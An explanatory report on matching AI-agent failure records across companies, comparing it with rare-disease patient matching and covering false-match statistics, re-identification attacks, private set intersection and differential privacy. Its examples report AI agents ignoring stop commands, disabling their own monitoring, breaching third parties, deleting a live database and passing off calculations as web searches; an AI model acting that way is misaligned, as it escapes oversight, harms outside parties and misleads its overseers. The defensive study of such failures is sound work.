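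Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss causes that the text doesn't state, and they suggest that large language models could find deeper connections. A network couldn't afford to have a large model read 50 million pairs, but it could use cheaper scores to shortlist pairs for the model. PhenomeCentral already searches in two steps. It first retrieves the 50 patients with the most similar features and everyone with the same candidate gene, then calculates full scores only for them.

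Removing the names of companies, products and places before computing the embeddings should also help, because the program would then compare descriptions of what the agent did and what happened just before. To test this, engineers could break the same tool for two quite different agents, have a different person write up each failure, and see how highly the program ranks the pair among thousands of unrelated records.

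### Fifty false candidates

N records form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 49,995,000 for 10,000 records. If the software wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it will produce about 50 false candidates. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of records, reaching about 200 at 20,000 records and about 5,000 at 100,000.

Police DNA databases have the same problem. Weir (2007), in *The Rarity of DNA Profiles*, notes that some people were surprised when different offenders had identical profiles, since profiles were known to be extremely rare. Weir explains these matches as an instance of the birthday problem. Matches are even more likely among relatives, because they inherit some of the same DNA. Similarly, AI failure records from one test environment may resemble each other in many fields even if the models misbehaved for different reasons.

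The number of real pairs also grows with the square of the number of records, as long as new records contain the same mix of failures. So a larger network has many more candidates to check, but not necessarily a higher proportion of false ones. That proportion depends most on how rare real pairs are. If 10,000 records contain 20 real pairs and the software finds half of them, an engineer will have 10 real matches and 50 false ones to sort through.

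A vocabulary with too few terms makes chance matches far more common. *Pheno-Ranker* describes a test with 1,000 simulated patients, each with two features from a list of 25. There are only 300 ways to choose two features, so a new patient should match about three others exactly by chance, and the test found three. In an AI network with 10,000 records, the same vocabulary, and two features per record, a new record would have about 33 exact matches by chance. *The Genomic Birthday Paradox* (Krawitz, Buske and colleagues, 2015) simulates how many cases a matching database needs, and the precision of patients' descriptions is one of the factors it varies.

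### When two patients share a gene by accident

Geneticists have calculated the risk of coincidence for individual genes. Akle, Chun and colleagues (2015), in *Mitigating False-Positive Associations in Rare Disease Gene Discovery*, warn that in a group of patients with the same symptoms, it isn't difficult to find two with variants in the same gene. They used data from more than 60,000 people to estimate how often variants occur in each gene. If two of ten patients have a variant in the gene MECP2, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.0014. For TTN, a very long gene in which variants are common, it is more than 0.999.

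*Calculating the statistical significance of rare variants* presents an online tool that adds up the frequencies of all the rare variants in a gene that would alter its protein. The tool is meant for cases in which researchers already know which gene the patients share.

Engineers could do a similar calculation for a tool or model. If a share q of all agents use a certain tool, the chance that at least two of n unrelated failures involve it is

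P = 1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1)

Suppose ten companies have reported agents that ignored a stop command. If 10% of agents run on a certain model, there is a 26% chance that at least two of the ten cases involve it, even if the model has nothing to do with the failure. For a tool that 0.5% of agents use, the chance is only 0.1%.

The second figure is strong evidence if the engineer already suspected that tool. But if the engineer checked 200 equally popular tools and found one that two cases shared, the chance of finding such a pair by accident was about 20%. Matching software searches every tool, model and trigger at once, so it will constantly find coincidences that would have been strong evidence if someone had predicted them.

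### Choosing a threshold

A network could require, say, three matching fields before it flags a pair. Police DNA databases have traditionally used this kind of rule, and Interpol, for example, requires a match at six or more places in the genome. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* (Laurent, Burgers and colleagues, 2026) shows why such rules work badly. A match at five places is often stronger evidence than a match at six, because the DNA at those five may be much rarer. A fixed rule that is safe for a small database also produces far too many false matches in a large one.

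They recommend starting from the number of false matches that staff can handle. If μ is that number and T is the number of comparisons, the acceptable false-match rate is

α = μ / T

Suppose a network has 10,000 records and receives 2,000 more in a year. This requires 20 million comparisons between new and old records and another 2 million among the new ones. If the staff can handle ten false candidates a year, the software can wrongly link at most one pair in 2.2 million. The yearly number will vary, but by the Poisson distribution it will be 15 or lower in 95% of years. When Laurent and colleagues set a target of ten false matches in simulated DNA databases, they got averages between 8.8 and 10.7.

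Finding the score that corresponds to a probability of one in 2.2 million is difficult for AI records. Laurent and colleagues can calculate it because geneticists know how common each DNA variant is and can treat places in the genome as nearly independent. SimPheny instead generates 10,000 random lists of features for each comparison and counts how many score at least as high as the real one, which is too few to estimate a probability much below 1 in 10,000. Doing better would take millions of realistic but unrelated AI records, which nobody has.

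Another way is to test the software on cases with known answers. Cooperstein and colleagues ran SimPheny on 404 patients whose diagnoses they had hidden from it. It produced 3,442 matches with other diagnosed patients, of which 271 involved the correct gene. SimPheny scores a match higher when the shared gene and features are less likely to be due to chance. The table gives the results at several score thresholds.

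| Minimum score | Correct matches | False matches | Share of all correct matches found | Share of flagged matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 251 | 1,480 | 92.6% | 85.5% |
| 2.5 | 185 | 400 | 68.3% | 68.4% |
| 3.5 | 110 | 85 | 40.6% | 43.6% |
| 4.5 | 51 | 11 | 18.8% | 17.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 3.5 adds 59 correct matches and 74 false ones, which most doctors would probably accept. Lowering it from 2.5 to 1.5 adds 66 correct matches and 1,080 false ones. That is about 16 false matches for each correct one, a poor ratio that the overall percentages obscure.

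When Cooperstein and colleagues added patients from three other sources, the share of false matches at a score of 4.5 stayed almost the same, at 16.3%, but the share of correct matches that reached 4.5 fell by half, to 9.4%. The new patients brought many more real matches, most of them with lower scores. An AI network that added companies with less detailed records might see a similar result, and would then have to lower its threshold or accept missing most of the new matches.

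A single threshold for all failures would also be wasteful. An engineer investigating a harmless formatting error won't want to read 16 false matches to find a real one, but if an agent has disabled its own monitoring, it is worth sending 16 emails to other companies to learn that this has happened before. A network could therefore let whoever submits a query choose how many doubtful matches to receive, up to some limit. The limit is needed because every extra result reveals something about another company's failures.

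## What a matching query can reveal

A company that files a case record may not mind if engineers elsewhere learn that an agent sent a web form it shouldn't have, but it will object if they can work out whose agent it was. Other people also have something to lose, including some who never agreed to take part.

### Users behind masked names

Even if a company masks names before sharing a transcript, a language model can often identify the speaker from what remains. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews its AI interviewer had conducted with 1,250 professionals. The interviewer had told the largest group that anything they shared "won't be personally attributed to you." A month later, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model with web search to compare interviewed scientists' descriptions of their projects with published papers, and identified six of 24 scientists.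 In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11, nine of them correctly as far as the researchers could verify. The searches cost $1 to $4 per person.

Lermen and colleagues identify people by matching. Their software extracts telling details from a text, turns them into embeddings, retrieves the most similar candidates and uses a language model to choose among them. A network could match AI failures in almost the same way, so better matching software will probably also be better at identifying people. In one test, they linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, with the software set to be right 99% of the time when it named someone. Adding the model's reasoning to the embedding search raised the share of people identified from 4.4% to 45.1%.

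Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much masking helps. They generated 822 artificial interviews about real people, each with about 800 words of answers, and the best models named the right person in just under half. Wen and Li then masked the remaining names of places, organizations and the like in a sample of the interviews whose subjects models could identify. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing revealing details with false ones halved average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

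These people were easier to find than most because they all had web pages about themselves. In the 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. At that rate, 10,000 shared transcripts would still identify about 340 people.

### Companies, third parties and the public

The deployer risks its reputation. Anyone who traces the pothole report to the deployer learns that its agent sent a city inspector out for nothing, and competitors may repeat the story to its customers.

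A developer can also reveal what it is working on. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), an internal-only research model mainly carried out the most severe intrusion that OpenAI has traced to its own models. Competitors would learn that such a model exists from an accurate entry in a record's model field, and they would learn something about how OpenAI made it from a list of recent changes to its training.

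The same review led OpenAI to notify dozens of outside organizations, starting with those whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they had disrupted. While it was still notifying them, OpenAI published anonymized summaries of broad types of activity. These summaries inform the public but are too vague for matching cases. A record that named the affected service would be easier to match, but it might point attackers to an unfixed weakness. OpenAI also found that its agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and it removed user images from hosting sites. A record that listed those sites would help readers find any remaining copies.

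Some descriptions could also help people misuse a model. If an engineer discovers that a particular error message makes an agent ignore its instructions, that message would be very useful in the trigger field, but anyone who read it could use it to cause the same failure. Li and Lermen and colleagues described their methods only in outline for this reason.

### When patients have to consent

The minimal case record leaves out the transcript and most other sensitive details. Similarly, under Matchmaker Exchange's consent policy (2017), whether a doctor needs a patient's consent depends on how likely it is that someone could identify the patient and how much harm that would do.

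| | What the doctor shares | In clinical care | In research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Names of candidate genes, names of diseases, standard terms for features | Usually no extra consent | Consent may be necessary |
| Level 2 | Any DNA variant; features that are highly sensitive or detailed enough to identify someone | Consent | Consent |

A gene's name reveals little about who the patient is, because many people have some variant in any given gene, but a particular variant may occur in only one family. Level 2 includes even variants that nobody suspects of causing the disease, because they identify the patient just as well.

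Under the policy, the doctor's reason for sharing the data also matters. Asking colleagues for advice is part of medical care, and *Points to consider for sharing variant-level information from clinical genetic testing* notes that matching on candidate genes serves diagnosis, one of the goals of that care. Research has other goals, so patients who gave samples for a study may have to agree separately to sharing. *"Matching" consent to purpose* (Dyke, Knoppers and colleagues, 2017) discusses this difference between care and research.

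Choosing a level for features takes judgment. "Seizure" belongs in level 1, but a long list of ordinary terms may describe only one person. The policy leaves the choice to the doctor and suggests removing some sensitive features. Patients can withdraw later, but data that others have already received may be impossible to retrieve.

An AI network could adopt the two levels fairly directly, with behavior terms and tool names in level 1, and transcripts and full prompts in level 2. The argument from purpose is weaker for AI, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form gets no diagnosis from a search for similar failures. That user is more like a research participant than a patient. Consent may also have to come from more people. A patient can usually consent alone, but an AI failure may involve a user, a deployer, a developer and a website owner, each with different information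 to protect.

### What a yes gives away

Even sharing less than level 1 may not be safe. GA4GH, the alliance behind Matchmaker Exchange's query format, also designed a service called a *Beacon*, which answers yes or no to questions such as whether any genome in a database has the letter A at position 100,735 on chromosome 3. *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* (Fiume, Cupak and colleagues, 2019) reports that 40 organizations had set up more than 100 Beacons by 2019. Some databases in Matchmaker Exchange ran one so that doctors could quickly check whether a match might exist.

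GA4GH knew that summaries of genetic data could leak private information. In 2008 researchers had shown that published averages from a study could reveal whether a particular person had taken part. *Controlling the signal* (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the US National Institutes of Health and other funders then restricted access to such data. GA4GH considered the risk acceptable for Beacons because each answer contained so little information, each database covered many people, and an attacker would already need to have a lot of the target's DNA data.

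But many answers together can reveal whether a given person is in a Beacon. Shringarpure and Bustamante (2015), in *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons*, simulated a Beacon with 1,000 people and found that 5,000 questions were enough to do this. They also used 1,000 questions to detect one person's genome in an existing Beacon. Some Beacons cover only people with one condition, such as autism, and their families, so finding a person in one can also reveal that they or a relative has the condition.

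Their method is a *likelihood-ratio test*, which compares how well two explanations fit the same answers. The attacker asks only about variants that the target carries. If the target is in the database and the data contain no errors, every answer will be yes. If the target isn't there, a yes means that somebody else has the variant. Each of the N people in the database has two copies of the relevant stretch of DNA, so for a variant with frequency f,

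P(yes if the target is absent) = 1 − (1 − f)^(2N)

The lower this probability, the more strongly a yes answer suggests that the target is present. The table shows the effect in a Beacon with 1,000 people, assuming the variants are independent.

| Frequency of the variant | Chance of a yes if the target is absent | How many times likelier a yes is if the target is present | Yes answers needed for a ratio of 100 to 1 |
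|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 1.00 | More than 2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 1.16 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 5.5 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 50 | 2 |

Shringarpure and Bustamante's version counts the yes answers and doesn't require the attacker to know how common each variant is. Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues, in *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks*, showed that the attack needs far fewer questions when the attacker looks up the frequencies and asks about the rarest variants first. In a Beacon of 251 Europeans, three questions were enough to detect every member they tested, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Even with East Asian frequencies, which fit the Europeans poorly, 36 questions were enough.

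The attacker still needs DNA data from the target or a close relative. Fiume and colleagues argue that getting this data is probably a more harmful breach than anything the Beacon adds.

### Rebuilding the genomes

*Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (Saleem, Cicek and Sav, 2025) describes a way to obtain the missing genomes from a Beacon itself. People who inherit one variant often inherit certain others with it, and public data show which variants tend to occur together. The attack first assigns the variants that the Beacon reports to its members at random. It then moves variants between members until the usual combinations appear, corrects the total for each variant, and repeats these two steps until almost nothing changes.

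The researchers tested this on simulated Beacons with 50 people and 1,000 variants. They scored the results by F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned variants and is 100% for a perfect reconstruction. When the Beacon also reported each variant's frequency among its members, as some do, the attack scored 70%, compared with 45% for the random distribution. When a Beacon with a different set of people gave only yes-or-no answers, the attack scored 53%, compared with 37% for the random distribution. Estimating the missing frequencies from the wrong population reduced the attack's score to 32%.

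An imperfect copy of a genome can still reveal whether its owner is in another database. Saleem and colleagues used their 50 reconstructions to search for the same people in a second Beacon, and detected 41 of them with at most 21 questions each, again with a false-positive rate of 5%. An attacker could therefore reconstruct a genome from a harmless database and look for its owner in one about a sensitive disease. To name the owner, the attacker would still need to know something else about that person, such as that they had joined the first database.

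Saleem and colleagues also describe an earlier attack that compares a Beacon's answers before and after someone joins. If only one person has joined, any answer that changes from no to yes reveals a variant that this person carries.

### Four suspects, then one

An exchange for AI failures would have far fewer members than a typical Beacon, and anyone can look up what each member's products do. In a five-company exchange that reports only whether another member has a matching case, the company with the pothole report could ask about it repeatedly, adding a detail each time.

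| Has another member seen an agent that | Answer | Members it could be |
|---|---|---|
| sent a real web form during an exercise? | Yes | 4 |
| did so with browser tool B? | Yes | 2, because only two mention the tool in their documentation |
| did so while taking spoken instructions? | Yes | 1, because only one sells a voice agent |

The company now knows which competitor's agent failed, even though the exchange included no names. It could have learned this by asking only the last question.

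More members would help, but a few unusual features can cancel the benefit. Among n members, one asks and one has the case. If features occur independently in shares q₁, q₂ and so on of the others, the average number of other members who also fit is

(n − 2) × q₁ × q₂ × …

In a network of 200 members where 10% use a certain tool and 2% offer a certain feature, the expected number with both is 0.4 if the two are independent. A description that mentions both will therefore often fit only one company.

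Something similar could have happened in August 2026, when a reporter asked the testing firm Irregular whether its faulty setup had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular declined to say, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). So few companies build models of this kind that a yes would have led many people to suspect Google. Constantin later reported that Irregular had already told Google about its case, so their suspicion would have been correct.

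A query can also identify the company that sends it. If the query included a contact address, as in Matchmaker Exchange, the other four companies would all learn which company had sent the false pothole report, even if none of them had a match.

Changes in the results over time can reveal just as much. If a query returns no match in April and a match in May, and one member launched a voice agent in between, the other members can probably guess whose case it is. Every record in the exchange describes a failure, so revealing that a company has filed one harms the company even without the details, much as revealing that a person's data is in a Beacon for a single disease harms that person.

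### Why rare details are hard to hide

Rarer details should get more weight in a similarity score, but they are also more likely to identify a single company.

Geneticists have measured how hard it is to separate the two. Raisaro and colleagues found that 85% of queries in the logs of a large public variant database concerned variants with frequencies below 1 in 1,000. They then tried a Beacon that answers yes only if at least two people have the variant. This largely stopped the attack, but it also hid about 40% of the variants, including those most likely to be useful in research. An AI network could not use this rule, because a company asking about a failure that only one other member has seen would always get a no, and those are the cases the network is supposed to find.

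Portugal's Beacon instead limits how much each user can learn about each person. In *The Portuguese Beacon*, Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated researchers who asked about random variants. With 2,504 people in the database, the researchers received an average of 1.7 accurate answers before the system began to hide people from them, and 30% got a false no to their first question. With 100,000 people, the average rose to 32.5 and no researcher's first answer was false. This method relies on large numbers, and an exchange of five companies, or even 100, is too small for it.

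The conflict is less severe for details that outsiders can't see. A product feature exposes a company only if the attacker knows which companies offer it, just as a rare variant exposes a person only if the attacker knows that the person carries it. Some details in the pothole report are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

| Detail | Value for matching | Who could use it to identify the company |
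|---|---|---|
| Sent a real web form during an exercise | Moderate | Few people, without other details |
| Used browser tool B, version 3.1 | Fairly high | Anyone who reads its product documentation |
| Took spoken instructions | Low, unless speech played a part | Anyone who knows its products |
| "Save draft" button failed just before | High | Perhaps the website's operator |
| City and exact date | Very low | City staff and anyone who heard about the complaint |

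The query can leave the city and the exact date to the full record, since they identify the company without helping to find a second case. The failed button is much more useful because it is rare and hardly anyone outside the company knows about it. But if a failed button reliably makes agents send forms they shouldn't, it is also the detail that someone planning to misuse the agents would most want to know.

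## Matching cases without disclosing them

Two companies can find out whether the same broken button preceded both of their failures without showing each other their records. The simplest way is to let a third party look at both sets of records. For some comparisons, cryptography can replace the third party.

### Letting a third party compare

A trusted intermediary receives records from every member, compares them, and tells members only what they need to know. DECIPHER's staff do part of this job by screening strangers' requests about patients. According to Foreman and colleagues, the staff ask the patient's clinician to contact the stranger directly, so the clinician decides whether to respond. The staff forward roughly two requests a day, which a small team can handle.

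An intermediary for AI failures could reveal a match in stages. Suppose it finds that the pothole report, in which an agent sent a real web form during an exercise, resembles another company's record. It first tells both companies only that they have a candidate match. If both agree, it shows each the other's behavior and tool fields, then the suspected triggers, and finally the names. Either company can stop at any stage. Staging is useful because many candidate matches are false. At one threshold in the tests of SimPheny, the patient-matching program, about two-thirds of the flagged matches were wrong. If staging exposed such errors before the last step, about two-thirds of the paired companies would not learn each other's names.

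The protection depends on contracts and the intermediary's honesty. Also, a company that stops halfway has already confirmed that it has a similar case, even if the other side never learns which company it is.

Storing the cases in one place is the bigger danger. *DatashareNetwork* (Lueks, Ledésert and colleagues, 2020) describes a search system designed for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), whose members wanted to search one another's confidential documents. The design avoids a central store because one would attract hackers, intelligence agencies and subpoenas. The ICIJ was willing to decide who could join, but didn't want its members to have to trust it with their privacy, since someone might then put pressure on it. A central store of AI failures would be a similar target, because it would list weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed. The intermediary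 can reduce the damage from a breach by holding only minimal records and leaving the transcripts with the companies.

### Posting a query without a name

AnoniMME, a design from 2018, would let a researcher query Matchmaker Exchange anonymously. The researcher posts the query in a public database, along with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message only the researcher can read. A doctor with a similar patient uses the key to encrypt their contact details and posts them as a reply. The researcher can then decide whether to get in touch.

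To hide who wrote a query, the researcher's software splits it into pieces that look like random numbers and sends one piece to each of several servers. Each server adds up the pieces it receives from everyone who posts in the same period. Combining the servers' totals reveals the queries but not who wrote them. This works only if the servers' operators don't pool the pieces they received, so independent organizations should run them. Several companies also need to post in each period. If only one does, anyone who can see which company connected to the servers knows whose query it is.

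Lueks and colleagues built a prototype of a similar system for the journalists. A journalist posts encrypted search terms on a bulletin board and proves membership with a token that doesn't reveal who holds it. Other members' computers collect the query when they are next online and send encrypted replies. The messages travel through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The system isn't designed to withstand an attacker who can monitor traffic across the whole internet.

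The prototype can handle more than 1,000 members with more than 1,000 documents each. Replies may take a day or more, but in an ICIJ survey of 70 members, 56% were willing to wait at least a day and another 21% would wait for hours. Engineers with an unexplained failure could probably wait that long too. The survey also supports staged disclosure, since 60% of the journalists wanted a screening conversation before deciding to share a document.

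Neither system can help a company that gives itself away in the query, for instance by mentioning a feature that only its product has.

### Private set intersection, step by step

*Private set intersection* lets two parties learn which items they have in common and nothing about the rest. Suppose each company has turned its cases into codes from a shared vocabulary. Comparing hashes of those codes (numbers that a public formula computes from them) would hide very little, because anyone can hash every term in the vocabulary and see which results match.

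An older cryptographic method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange offers a way around this. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020) explains how to use it to compare a person's movements with those of infected people. For two companies, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Each company hashes its codes.
2. Each raises its hashes to a secret power and sends the results to the other.
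3. Each raises the numbers it received to its own secret power.
4. They compare the final numbers. Equal numbers mean equal codes.

The table shows an example in which each company has three codes. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5. To keep the numbers small, the companies divide every result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

| Company and code | Hash | After its own power | After the other's power |
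|---|---|---|---|
| A: sent a real web form | 3 | 4 | **12** |
| A: ignored a stop command | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A: deleted a live database | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| B: sent a real web form | 3 | 13 | **12** |
| B: emailed a customer | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| B: invented a test result | 9 | 8 | 6 |

For its web form, A calculates 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4. B receives the 4 and calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. For B's own web form, B applies the power of 5 first and A then applies the power of 3. The result is also 12, because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a. 12 is the only number that appears in both halves of the last column, so the companies share one code.

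With a number as small as 23, B could find A's secret by trying every power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent calculation on elliptic curves, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret with an ordinary computer.

The procedure takes little computation. *A Note on Cryptographic Algorithms for Private Data Analysis* (2020) puts it at roughly one exponentiation for each item on either side, or about 1,000 for two companies with 500 codes each. But every pair of members has to run the procedure, and 200 members form 19,900 pairs.

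If B returns A's numbers in their original order, A can tell which codes matched. If B shuffles them first, A learns only how many matched. *Record linkage based patient intersection cardinality for rare disease studies* (Kussel, Brenner and colleagues, 2022) describes a different cryptographic method that lets hospitals count the rare disease patients they have in common. An AI exchange could use such a count as the first stage of disclosure. The exchange could also use the count to check for duplicates, since a developer and a deployer may both have filed the same event.

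Comparing all of a company's codes at once can also produce a false match if one record mentions a web form and another a broken button, but no single case involved both. Lueks and colleagues avoid this by mixing a document number into each code after applying the secret power. A search then shows which terms occur together in one document, and nobody can tell from the published codes whether two documents share a term.

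The method also does not hide the match itself. *DP-PSI* (2022) proposes adding random noise to protect matches too, but the noise could hide a company's only match.

### When the codes are almost the same

Private set intersection finds only exact matches, so it cannot match even two neighboring versions of a tool, because their hashes are unrelated. The simplest remedy is to submit broader terms as well, such as "browser tool B, any version" or "contacted an outside party". This produces more coincidental matches and discloses more, because each company learns about a shared broad term even when the cases have nothing else in common.

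Written descriptions are harder. *Locality-sensitive hashing* gives similar texts the same code more often than dissimilar ones. One version draws a random plane through the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the texts' meanings, and records a 1 or a 0 depending on which side of the plane a text falls. If the angle between two embeddings is θ degrees, the chance that both get the same digit is

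1 − θ/180.

Suppose each record gets 20 codes of 16 binary digits, with each digit set by a new random plane. Two descriptions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have an 83% chance of sharing at least one complete code, while two unrelated descriptions have about a 0.03% chance. The companies can compare these codes by private set intersection. But a 16-digit code has only 65,536 possible values, so a dishonest member could try them all. Longer codes would be harder to guess but would miss more real matches.

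Cryptographers have developed *fuzzy* private set intersection to compare nearby values directly. Many versions divide the space into a grid and check neighboring cells. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) explains that this multiplies the work by 2^d when each item consists of d numbers. The factor is 16 for four numbers, but far too large to be practical for a typical embedding, which has several hundred.

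Newer methods avoid that growth. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) presents a method that compares two sets of 256 items, each with 16 numbers, in half a second using 25 megabytes of data. An earlier method took 30 seconds and 181 megabytes for the same task. The newer method is fast enough for an exchange, but reducing an embedding to 16 numbers would lose much of what distinguishes one failure from another.

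A long string of zeros and ones may be a better format. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) describes a system that finds people who have registered with more than one aid organization, even if their records differ slightly. The system counts the positions at which two strings differ and runs about a hundred times faster than earlier systems. An exchange could use random planes to turn embeddings into such strings, then compare them the same way. However, aid organizations are looking for two records of one person, and nobody seems to have tested this approach on separate failures with a common cause.

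### A member who submits everything

Suppose the shared vocabulary has 500 behavior codes. A dishonest member can submit all 500 and learn every code the other company holds. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the member follows every step correctly and lies only about which cases it has. *EsPRESSo* (2011) notes that one of the standard security models assumes that parties do not misrepresent their inputs. The stricter model covers members who break the procedure's rules, but it doesn't ensure that a submitted code describes a real case.

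The exchange could limit each member to ten codes per comparison, but a member could still submit the whole vocabulary over 50 comparisons, so the exchange would also need an annual limit. An honest company with 30 unexplained failures would then have to choose which ones to submit.

Oliveira and colleagues face the same problem with Portugal's Beacon, a genetic database that limits how much each user can learn about each person. The limit works only if everyone has a single account and users don't combine their answers. Oliveira and colleagues keep the limit's exact size secret so that groups of users can't plan around it. A company could similarly join an AI exchange more than once through its subsidiaries unless somebody checked who owned them.

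Combining fields makes guessing much harder. If a code combines one of 500 behaviors, one of 200 tools and one of 300 triggers, there are 30 million possibilities, far too many to try under any reasonable limit. But two engineers must then choose the same value for all three fields. Even if they agree on each field 80% of the time, the exchange would miss almost half of the real matches.

Another remedy is for an auditor to inspect the evidence for each case and sign its code, and for the software to reject unsigned codes. This stops guessing almost completely, but it brings back a trusted third party. At least the auditor would see only one company's evidence at a time, and wouldn't need to keep it or learn about matches.

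### Noise that hides one case

An exchange may also want to publish how many members have seen each kind of failure, but exact counts can expose a company, just as changes in search results can.

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect what the exchange publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A procedure M that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E,

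Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller privacy parameter, ε, gives stronger protection. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with a particular record as without it, so no one can be sure from the result whether the record was included.

The usual method for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution. If one record can change the count by at most 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. This hardly matters when a failure rises from 400 cases to 600, but it hides the difference between one case, which is an isolated failure, and two, which are a possible match. The table uses a whole-number version of the noise, like the one in Urania.

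| True number of cases | Chance that the exchange publishes two or more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 400 | Almost 100% |

In a vocabulary with 1,000 terms that nobody has ever used, about 100 would appear to have at least two cases.

In practice the noise would have to be larger. Repeated counts of the same records weaken privacy, because anyone can average them to reduce the noise. If ten monthly reports share a total ε of 1 equally, the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 14. The definition also protects only one record, and a company wants to hide all of its records. If a single company may contribute up to 50 cases to a count, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 71 to hide its participation at an ε of 1.

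Deliberately false answers have a similar drawback. Wan and colleagues protect Beacons by reversing the answers about the variants that best distinguish members of a database from outsiders. In an exchange for AI failures, the most distinguishing details would often be the rare ones, and a false "no" about them would hide the match.

### Summaries of conversations nobody reads

All of these methods start with cases that somebody has already noticed. AI developers have also built systems that look for patterns in users' conversations without showing those conversations to their researchers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's version, now called Anthropic Insights. A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. The system clusters similar answers, and a model writes a title and short summary for each cluster. Processing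 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its answers and out of the cluster summaries. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, another model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

The minimum sizes vary between studies. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) counted a task only if it had at least 15 conversations from five accounts. If an agent ignores a stop command once in 10 million conversations, Anthropic would have to analyze about 150 million to expect 15 examples. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful" for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

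A more common failure might have enough cases to meet the minimum. At the rate OpenAI measured, a sample of 250,000 replies would contain about 88 cases of calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search. But a system that grouped conversations by topic would scatter these cases among conversations about tax forms, recipes and homework. The researcher would have to ask about the model's behavior instead, such as whether it misreported what it had done.

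The wording of that question matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The appendix recommends letting the model answer "nothing notable".

The appendix accompanies Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which describes a pilot with researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the clusters and counts. The pilot excluded business customers, and Anthropic found it slow and expensive, partly because staff reviewed every cluster description before releasing it. An exchange would have to work faster if it needed an answer while the logs still existed.

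Anthropic also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to look for leaks in the results. In two weeks they identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially, partly to make such links less likely. The tool's name could be the most useful detail in the cluster for someone trying to match failures, and higher minimums will remove even more of the rare cases.

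Dropping a small group doesn't always hide it, either. In the appendix's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The remaining conversation must have shown high frustration, even if the system withholds that category.

Clio's protections come with no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and extracted the patient's medical history from up to 65% of them, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

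Urania, from Google, does have such a guarantee. It adds noise when it forms the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each, and it skips any cluster whose noisy count is too low. For each conversation in a sample, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and writes the summary from the most frequent keywords alone. Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

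This design is even less suited to rare failures than Clio. The guarantee prevents any one conversation from noticeably changing the summary, and the fixed list may have no word for a new kind of failure. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) also points out that the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a user who contributes many gets weaker protection.

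Anthropic makes an exception when its staff use Clio to look for abuse. They turn off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace a result back to an account. Only a small number of authorized employees may see the results. For rare cases, then, the company relies on restricting access, much as a trusted intermediary would.

### Choosing a protection

An exchange could combine methods. For example, it could use private set intersection to find companies whose failures involved the same tool version, then bring in an intermediary only for the pairs that match.

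| Kind of case | Most suitable protection | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A serious failure with details that could identify the company | Trusted intermediary with staged disclosure | The intermediary can leak or be forced to disclose what it holds |
| A failure that a company doesn't want to be seen asking about | Anonymous query with encrypted replies | Needs many active members, and the wording may reveal the sender |
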